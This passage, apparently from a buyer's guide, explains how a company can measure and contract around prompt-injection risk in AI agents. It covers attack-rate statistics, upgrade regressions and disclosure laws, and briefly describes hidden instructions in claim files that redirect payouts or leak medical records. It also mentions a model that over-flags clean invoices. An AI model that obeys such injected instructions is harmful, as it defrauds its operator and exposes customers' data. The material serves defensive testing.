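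The insurer also needs to know what a successful attack would cost. Suppose the typical attack redirects a payout of $8,000. With ten injected documents a month, the expected loss is about $4,100 a month with Opus 4.8 and $490 with Opus 4.7. If an employee has to approve every change of bank details and catches nine in ten of the malicious ones, the losses fall to about $410 and $49. Opus 4.8 with the approval step would then have slightly lower expected losses than Opus 4.7 without it, so the way the insurer sets up the agent can matter as much as its choice of model.

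Employees may catch fewer than nine in ten malicious changes. If they approve 400 genuine changes a month and a malicious one reaches them every two months, they see about 800 genuine changes for each malicious one. Most people would stop looking carefully. The insurer could measure the catch rate by occasionally inserting fake malicious changes and counting how many the employees catch.

Requiring approval for payments also doesn't protect the medical report. A leak of health data could cost far more than $8,000, and an average loss doesn't describe that risk well. Limiting the agent's access protects the report better. An agent that can open only the current claim can't read another customer's file, and one without an email account can't email it to anyone. These limits work however the attacker words the instruction, as long as ordinary software enforces them. If they are only written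 in the agent's prompt, the model has to enforce them, and the attacker is trying to make the model ignore its instructions.

Zang's rule in *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety* is that the model proposes actions, and the company's own system approves and carries them out. For the insurer, this means that separate software checks every proposed payment against the policyholder's record, and that the agent's login expires quickly and covers only the functions it needs. Zang works for Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications, but most of these controls don't require Promptfoo's product.

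In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also warned that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, and advised them to design systems that limit the damage. This advice is useful even to buyers whose vendors publish no attack rates. But it can't help the insurer choose between two models, so buyers still need the published figures for that.

### When no attack succeeds

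In July, Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded in any of its 129 browser scenarios against Opus 5 with auto mode on. The insurer's staff then ask to have browser access restored.

The limit of 3/n that applied to FAR.AI's failed jailbreak attempts, known as the rule of three, also applies here. If the true success rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all fail is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one for which that chance is 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 129 scenarios, the limit is about 2.3%, so the true share of breakable scenarios could be anywhere from zero to one in 43. If the insurer's agent visits 50 suppliers' websites and each one resembles a scenario in the test, one of them might be breakable.

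Each scenario had ten attempts, but attempts on the same page aren't independent, so the insurer can't count them as 1,290 trials and claim a limit of 0.23%.

The 2.3% figure isn't a guaranteed maximum, because the suppliers' websites may differ from Anthropic's scenarios and later attackers may use better methods. It also applies only to the protected product that Anthropic tested. The insurer's API agent doesn't have auto mode, so it keeps the browser closed.

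There is much less evidence for desktop use. Attackers broke one of the 14 cases against Opus 5 with probes and thinking on. By an exact version of the same calculation, the true share of breakable cases could be as high as about 30%. Even if attackers had broken none of the 14, the true share could have been as high as 19%. The rates for Opus 5 look excellent, but 14 cases are too few to establish that a desktop agent is safe for any particular company.

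### The insurer's own test

The insurer therefore runs its own test, which VentureBeat recommends before any agent goes live. It sets up a copy of the claims program with invented customers, removes the personal details from old claim files, and hides an attack in each file. The agent runs with the prompt, permissions and safeguards it will have in production. A simple program then checks whether the bank details changed or a file left the system, so nobody has to judge the agent's answers.

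By the rule of three, about 300 independent trials without a successful attack would support a claim that the attack success rate is below 1%, since 0.99^300 is just under 5%. But a model with a true rate of 0.5% would have only a 22% chance of passing, and even one with a true rate of 0.1% would fail about a quarter of the time. If one attack succeeds, the insurer needs about 473 trials in total to support the same claim. It has to decide in advance whether to extend the test, because a team that keeps adding trials until the result looks good will eventually approve a bad model.

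Suppose 6 of the 300 attacks succeed against Opus 4.7. The estimated rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. The insurer can't claim a rate below 1%, and its estimated exposure rises from 0.06 to 0.2 compromises a month. Anthropic's 0.61% may still be right, since the software, attacks and permissions were all different, but the insurer should use the figure for its own agent. An approval step that catches nine in ten compromises would reduce 0.2 a month to about one harmful compromise every four years. The insurer accepts this risk and goes ahead with Opus 4.7.

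Comparing two models takes more trials than checking one. To detect a rise from p₁ to p₂, the usual approximation for the number of trials per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size (80% power). For a rise from 2% to 5%, n is about 585 for each model, or 1,170 in all. A rise from 2% to 10% needs only about 135 per model, while a rise from 2% to 3% needs about 3,800. Few companies will build a test that large, so most can't reliably detect small rises.

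All of these numbers assume independent trials, which is the assumption a buyer's test is most likely to violate. A buyer can easily get 600 trials by writing 30 poisoned invoices and running each one 20 times, but an agent that misses the trick in an invoice once will often miss it again. If ρ is the correlation between two attempts on the same document (0 for none, 1 for identical results) and each document gets m attempts, then N trials are equivalent to about N ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones.

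| Correlation between attempts on one document | What 600 trials are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 600 |
| 0.1 | 207 |
| 0.3 | 90 |
| 1 | 30 |

Even a modest correlation makes the test far too small to detect the rise from 2% to 5%. Repeats are still useful for learning whether a persistent attacker could eventually break a particular document, but they can't replace more documents. Three hundred invoices that all contain a fake message from the claims manager test essentially one attack, even if the wording varies. The documents should also differ in type, where the attack is hidden, the argument the attacker uses and the action the attacker wants.

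The procurement advice on the personal blog tianpan.co is to run such a test at least three times and report the average and the spread. This helps with ordinary accuracy, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. It helps much less with rare attacks, because three runs of the same 100 documents would show the insurer how much results vary between runs but would still cover only 100 documents.

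### Testing an upgrade

Anthropic releases Opus 5.5 on September 22. The new card mainly compares it with Opus 5, but the insurer still runs Opus 4.7, so the comparison leaves out two earlier upgrade steps. The published evidence is still encouraging. Opus 5 resisted prompt injection about as well as Opus 4.7 on the desktop, and Anthropic reports similar or better resistance for Opus 5.5 than for Opus 5.

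The low refusal rate of Opus 5.5 for malicious requests is a smaller concern for this insurer, because its users are its own trained claims staff and it worries mainly about outsiders. Anthropic has also added a filter that checks an agent's actions before they take effect, but according to Help Net Security it screens coding agents, so the insurer shouldn't count on it for a claims desktop.

An upgrade can make a company's agent less secure even when the vendor's published scores improve, so good scores aren't enough to justify upgrading. Zang describes a customer whose agent moved from OpenAI's GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. On Promptfoo's test, the share of prompt injection attacks it resisted fell from 94% to 71%. The newer model followed instructions more literally, including those hidden in retrieved documents. The customer fixed the problem with an output filter, tighter control over the agent's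 tools and a revised system prompt.

Zang doesn't give the number of trials, which affects how likely it is that the increase was due to chance. One success in 17 trials against the old model and five in 17 against the new one would produce exactly these percentages, and Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.17. With 100 trials each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The example is still a good warning, and the proposed mechanism is plausible, but a buyer who reports such a result to a vendor should include the counts.

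The insurer avoids unexpected model changes by naming an exact version in its software, which is called pinning. A post on tianpan.co describes a company whose vendor changed a model without notice a few days after the contract was signed. The company's support agent then sent about 14% of refund requests to the wrong queue. The blogger doesn't name the company, so nobody can check the story. Whether or not it is true, the insurer can protect itself at little cost by keeping the pinned version in use while it runs the newer one on test cases and waits for the results.

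In joint guidance issued in 2024, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies similarly tell organisations to evaluate an AI system fully before redeploying it with a new version. Organisations should check that accuracy, performance and security are within acceptable limits, but the guidance doesn't define those limits. The insurer has to set its own numerical limits, and should do so before anyone sees the results, because a team that wants the new model may otherwise find a reason to accept any decline.

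The insurer can derive its tolerance from its estimate of harm. Suppose it will accept at most one extra harmful compromise every three years. It expects 120 injected documents a year, and one successful attack in ten gets past approval. A rise of d in the attack success rate adds 120 × 0.1 × d harmful compromises a year. Setting this equal to one third gives d = 0.028, so the insurer tolerates a rise of about 3 percentage points. That happens to match the trigger that Conley and Chang proposed after Cisco's tests, but the insurer has derived it from its own losses and plans a test large enough to detect a rise of that size.

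It runs both models on the same 600 documents. Here are three possible results, if 12 attacks succeed against the old model.

| Successes against the new model | Attack success rate | Change from 2.0%, with 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 600 | 2.5% | +0.5 points (−1.2 to +2.2) | Adopt |
| 24 of 600 | 4.0% | +2.0 points (+0.1 to +3.9) | Restrict the agent or add controls |
| 48 of 600 | 8.0% | +6.0 points (+3.6 to +8.4) | Wait |

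In the top row, the whole interval lies below 3 points, so the insurer has good evidence that any decline is tolerable. This is a stronger reason to adopt the model than the lack of a statistically significant decline. In a test with only 50 documents, one success against the old model and three against the new would not differ significantly either, but the true rise in the success rate could be more than 11 points. If a buyer adopts every model that shows no significant decline, running smaller tests makes adoption more likely because they are less able to detect a real decline.

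In the middle row, the new model is probably somewhat worse, and the decline may exceed the tolerance. The insurer could let the new model read documents while the old one keeps operating the desktop, or require a second approval for large payouts. If the second approval cuts the share of successful attacks that get through from one in ten to one in twenty, the tolerance doubles to almost 6 points, and the whole interval falls below it. The insurer should test the second approval before relying on it.

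Waiting makes sense in the bottom row, where even the low end of the interval exceeds the tolerance. But the insurer goes without the new model's better work while it waits, and the vendor will eventually retire the old version. The insurer can use the time to send the vendor the counts and find out which kinds of document caused the failures. If a few kinds account for most of the 48 successes, it may be able to route those to people and adopt the model for the rest.

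The test should also include several hundred clean claims. A model that treats every invoice as suspicious would do well against attacks but leave the staff to process the claims by hand. Zang recommends comparing refusals, false alarms and the use of sensitive tools between the old and new versions. The insurer can set limits on these in the same way, such as no more than 2 extra interruptions per 100 clean claims.

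The insurer soon faces another decision, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi noticed some decline on its safeguard measures, but not enough to worry him. The insurer can reuse its clean claims and its test program, but it should update the attacks regularly and run any new ones on both the old and new models.

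## What buyers can require by law and by contract

The hypothetical insurer had to ask Anthropic which safeguards would run on its agent, and it needed to keep Opus 4.7 while it tested newer models. The insurer has little legal help with either. None of the rules in the table requires a vendor to tell buyers how often attacks on a model succeed, or to compare a new model with its predecessor. A buyer who wants a right to those figures has to write it into the contract.

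| Rule | Who must inform whom | Applies from | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models inform firms that build on them | August 2025 (August 2027 for older models) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models inform the public | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
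| New York RAISE Act | Large developers inform the public and the state | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| US memorandum M-26-04 | Vendors inform federal agencies that buy language models | December 2025 | Loss of the contract |
| US General Services Administration (GSA) clause | Contractors inform the government's contracting officer | October 2026 | Loss of the contract and some of the cost of removing the system |

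### Disclosure laws for AI developers

The EU AI Act comes closest to giving a business customer a right to safety information. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must give firms that build it into their own AI systems enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations. A company that builds its own agent, like the insurer, would generally qualify if it operated in the EU, but one that only uses a finished chatbot would not.

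A serious vulnerability to attack is surely a limitation, but Annex XII, which sets the minimum contents of this documentation, doesn't include test results. It covers matters such as the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, architecture and training data. Test results belong in a separate technical file that the provider must show to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, so a regulator can obtain results that a customer can't.

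The EU's Code of Practice for these models, which developers can sign to show that they comply, gives customers somewhat more. Its documentation form marks which items go to firms building on the model and which go only to the authorities, and it has no field for attack success rates. But signatories promise to provide further information on request, normally within 14 days, when a firm needs it to understand the model's limitations for its own system. The insurer could use this to ask for the number of successful attacks in each of Anthropic's 14 desktop cases. Anthropic might reply that the figures are confidential or unnecessary, and the Code doesn't settle who would be right.

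Signatories with the most capable models must also send the AI Office a safety and security model report before release. It covers large-scale dangers, such as biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control over AI. Customers don't receive the report, and the developer has to publish a summary only if that helps to assess or reduce those dangers.

California's SB 53 requires a transparency report with each new frontier model, which the developer can include in its system card. The report must give basic information such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, which is far above the harm from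 a hijacked claims agent that pays $8,000 into the wrong account.

The same definition limits the law's ban on misleading statements to those about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. Anthropic's claim that safeguards closed the gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7 was about prompt injection, so the ban wouldn't apply even if a court found the claim misleading, though general laws against deceptive advertising might apply.

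SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which is a policy for managing the worst risks, and they can be fined for breaking it. The effect depends on what the developer has promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from established risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" even for decisions as important as pausing development. Commitments worded this way are hard to break, and Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. Fining companies for breaking their own policies also gives them a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments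 had weakened over time without a clear justification.

New York's RAISE Act similarly requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. According to a notice from the law firm Crowell & Moring, the Attorney General set up a unit on November 17, 2026 to lead enforcement of the Act and other AI safety laws. Illinois SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, but these would help an ordinary buyer only if the auditors looked at prompt injection and customers could see the findings.

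These laws are mainly meant to protect the public from disasters, so they do little for a company choosing an email agent. They do make it harder for a large developer to publish nothing, but a card can meet the legal minimum and still leave out every figure the insurer used.

### What US agencies must request

Public buyers have more power because they can refuse to buy. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the memorandum also known as M-26-04, comes from the White House budget office and covers almost every language model that a federal agency buys. National security systems are exempt. In each solicitation, the agency must request four things from the vendor:

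- an acceptable use policy
- model, system or data cards
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report bad outputs.

OMB says the cards often include identified risks, mitigations and benchmark scores, but doesn't specify which scores. Google's card for Gemini 3.7 Flash would presumably be enough, even though it gives no attack success rate for prompt injection.

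The gap exists because the memorandum implements an executive order against ideological bias in AI. Its two principles are that models should be truthful and politically neutral. Agencies may ask for more, including evaluation results and the filters a reseller has added, but these requests should relate directly to those principles. The memorandum mentions red teaming only as a way to find bias. An agency worried about hidden instructions in its email would have to justify its questions on other grounds.

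A footnote lets agencies use vendors' disclosures more broadly when they compare offers, provided the solicitation lists the relevant criteria. An agency could therefore state in the solicitation that it will score bids partly on attack success rates for the surface it plans to use. A vendor that left the figure out would lose points, a more direct penalty than the buyers' suspicion that economists hoped would lead firms to disclose voluntarily.

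Hickok (2026) criticised the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies have to add the new terms to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending them. The memorandum expires after two years, in December 2027, unless OMB decides otherwise.

Public buyers elsewhere can use the EU's voluntary model contractual clauses for AI procurement. The clauses have annexes where the parties write down the accuracy levels the system must reach and the measures that will keep it robust and secure. They don't include an attack success rate, but a public body could add one to an annex, along with the test for measuring it.

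### The GSA clause and a notice of weaker safeguards

A contract clause from the GSA, which buys for much of the US government, comes closest to a duty to report regressions. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, a contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days of a material change that "decreases safety guardrails or behavioral constraints". The same deadline applies if a change makes outputs materially more biased, or degrades their truthfulness or the model's performance.

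It is unclear whether the upgrade from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have triggered that duty. Anthropic didn't remove a guardrail, but more attacks got past the probes. A government lawyer could argue that this weakened the model's behavioural constraints or its performance, while a contractor could argue that the protections were the same and that a "slight regression" isn't material. The published accounts of the clause mention no numerical threshold that would settle the question.

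Contractors must also give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a language model, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). With that notice, the agency would at least know that a new model was coming and could read its card.

The seven-day duty also applies only when the model changes, so it would not cover a weakness that new tests reveal in an unchanged model, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. Buyers need to be told about such weaknesses as much as about upgrades.

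Besides notice, the clause gives the government the right to run its own automated assessments of a model's safety and to suspend use at any time. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that when a system works through intermediate steps, such as retrieving documents or acting as an agent, the contractor must provide a summary of those steps and an audit trail. An agency could use these records to find which document misled an agent.

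The GSA issued the final text on September 28, 2026, and it took effect on October 19. It covers GSA purchases in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. The GSA plans formal rulemaking, so the terms may change. A memo from GSA (2026) lets officers add new clauses to existing contracts "with appropriate consideration", meaning the contractor must get something in return.

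The final version is narrower than earlier drafts. Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026) describes a March draft that applied to any contract for AI capabilities and included simultaneous access to old and new models. Companies objected strongly, and the GSA revised the draft in June. BSA, a software industry group, then asked for changes to the notice terms and for widely available evaluation methods in place of undisclosed government ones.

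BSA has a point, since a vendor can't prepare for a standard it has never seen and could lose a contract because of a badly designed secret test. But vendors can train a model to do well on a public test, which is why Gray Swan keeps its test items private. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the method and the pass mark but keep the attacks secret.

Many agencies buy through a reseller or an integrator that doesn't control the model. OMB accepts that such a vendor can provide only what the developer is willing to share. The GSA clause still holds the contractor responsible, and Legal 500 advises contractors to write matching duties into their agreements with suppliers. A private company that gets Claude or GPT through a cloud provider has the same problem and should check that its supplier can obtain the information it promises.

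### Whether a system card binds the vendor

A system card on its own probably commits the vendor to very little. A statement usually binds a seller if it becomes part of the contract. Under US law on the sale of goods, a factual claim about a product can become an express warranty if it is part of the basis of the bargain. But it isn't settled whether access to an online model counts as goods, and commercial contracts commonly state that the signed document is the whole agreement. A buyer who relied on a false figure published by the vendor could still have a claim, though the rules differ between countries.

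Most buyers will have difficulty challenging a card's figures because the figures are true. Suppose 5% of attacks succeed against a customer's browser agent running Opus 4.8. Anthropic's card gives a rate of 0.5%, measured in a particular test with its own web pages and attackers. That figure isn't a promise that customers will see the same rate, and the customer's higher rate doesn't make it false.

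A warranty is a vendor's promise that something is or will be true, and the buyer can claim a remedy if it isn't. A published regression is instead a statement of limitations, a description of what may go wrong, and it may even protect the vendor. If the insurer upgraded to Opus 4.8 and lost money because of a hidden instruction on the desktop, Anthropic could point out that it had reported this weakness before the insurer signed. This gives buyers another reason to read the card and vendors a selfish reason to be candid.

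Standard terms offer little beyond this. In its business terms of November 2023, OpenAI promised that its services would materially conform to the documentation it gave the customer, and otherwise supplied them "as is". A customer might argue that a system card counts as documentation, but would have to show that a report on past tests describes how the service must behave. Under its commercial terms, Anthropic has also supplied its services "as is". Both companies have limited their liability to roughly what the customer paid over the previous year, which could be far less than the cost of leaking medical records. These terms change, so a buyer should check the version it is about to sign.

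A figure becomes a contractual promise only if the contract repeats it along with the conditions needed to interpret it. A warranty that a model is "resistant to prompt injection" is nearly useless. A usable warranty would specify the model, the safeguards, the test, who runs it, the number of attempts and the highest acceptable attack success rate. It would also say whether a measured rate just above the limit counts as a breach, since the excess could be due to chance.

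Few vendors are likely to accept such a warranty, because they can't control what attackers will invent next year or what permissions a customer gives its agent. A vendor that did accept might insist on an easy test. Most buyers will do better to ask for information and time, which are easier for the vendor to give and let the buyer act before it suffers a loss.

### Terms worth asking for

The GSA clause is a useful starting point because vendors that sell to the US government already have to work with it. The table compares the clause's terms, as FedScoop and Legal 500 describe them, with what the insurer might request.

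| Subject | The insurer's request | Nearest term in the GSA clause |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | An exact version, including any model that takes over some requests | 30 days' written notice before a model is added or replaced |
| Retirement | Six months' notice | Notice within 5 business days of the developer's own |
| Test results | Results for the old and new models on the same named tests | The government may run its own assessments |
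| Safeguards | A list of those included, with notice before any is removed or relaxed | Notice within 7 days if a material change weakens them |
| Incidents | Notice within 72 hours | Notice within 72 hours, then daily updates |
| Delay or exit | The right to stay on the old version during testing, or leave without a fee | The right to suspend use, and help with moving data |

The contract should give the model's full version identifier and list any fallback models, because a vendor may run two versions under one name, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, or pass some requests to another model. OpenAI and Anthropic already let API customers choose a fixed version, so they should be able to grant this request easily for those customers.

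A buyer can use a fixed model version only until the vendor retires it. Anthropic's published policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and it lists the earliest date each current model might be retired. OpenAI publishes a shutdown date for each model it is retiring. Neither policy lets a customer postpone a retirement on the grounds that the replacement is less resistant to attacks.

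Sixty days' notice is tight for the insurer. If it buys through a reseller that passes on the notice five business days later, it has about 53 days left to update its attacks, run 600 documents through both models, read the failures and possibly find another vendor. Six months would be more comfortable. If the vendor won't agree to that, the insurer should keep a second model tested and ready, which is expensive but doesn't require anyone's consent.

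The insurer should ask for both models' attack success rates on each surface it uses, along with the number of attempts, the reasoning setting and the safeguards in place. It should also ask for the number of successes in each scenario and the rate of false alarms, which the Opus 4.8 card left out. The vendor has usually calculated them already. The contract should fix the list of tests in advance so that the vendor can't drop one that goes badly, but should let the vendor add harder tests as old ones stop producing successful attacks.

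Incident notice needs to cover more than it does in the GSA clause. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), an incident has to affect a model used for the contract and possibly put government data at risk. The insurer can't rely on the vendor to report every successful attack, because the vendor may never learn that a fake invoice fooled one customer's agent. But the vendor will know when its own testers, or outside researchers, find an attack that works well against a model its customers are using. The insurer should ask to be told about those attacks too, even if the vendor withholds the details until it has a fix.

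The other terms do little for the insurer unless it can also delay an upgrade or end the contract. Otherwise, it could receive an honest report of a serious regression and still have to accept the new model or keep paying for one it can't safely use. The simplest such term lets the customer end the contract and recover prepaid fees if the replacement fails a test both sides agreed on. The insurer could propose its own upgrade test.

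How much of this a buyer gets will depend on its bargaining power. According to Mondaq, the GSA clause overrides vendors' commercial terms, but a mid-sized insurer has no such power. It has the best chance of negotiating terms before it signs or when it renews a large order. If it can get only one or two, the fixed version and a long retirement notice are probably the most valuable, because they give it time to run its own tests.

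### What an outside audit could add

A contract can require a vendor to provide test results, but most customers can't check them. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving independent auditors access to non-public information so they can verify developers' safety claims, much as financial auditors check company accounts. Auditors would set their own criteria, so they wouldn't be limited to the tests a developer chose.

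For Opus 4.8, an auditor could have seen how the 143 successful desktop attacks were spread across the 14 cases, and whether the probes used a more lenient setting than on Opus 4.7. It could also have looked for tests that Anthropic ran but left out of the card, and challenged the sentence about closing the gap before publication. Customers would have needed only the auditor's conclusions, so Anthropic could have kept the details of its defences secret.

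The proposal has four assurance levels. The first matches the best of current practice. The second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more non-public information and relies less on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible, according to the paper. A buyer who hears that a model has been "audited" should ask which level the audit met and whether it covered prompt injection on the surface the buyer uses.

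Auditors' independence would be hard to protect if developers choose and pay them, because a strict auditor may lose business to a lenient one. The paper recommends disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a body to supervise the auditors. It also recommends that governments make audits part of their procurement requirements, which would create paying demand for audits and help buyers too small to demand one themselves.

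Frequent releases can also make an audit outdated before it is published. A three-month audit of Opus 4.8 would have appeared after Opus 5 had replaced it. The paper proposes that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger a new review, with automated monitoring in between. A buyer could also require the vendor by contract to say with each update whether the last audit still applies.
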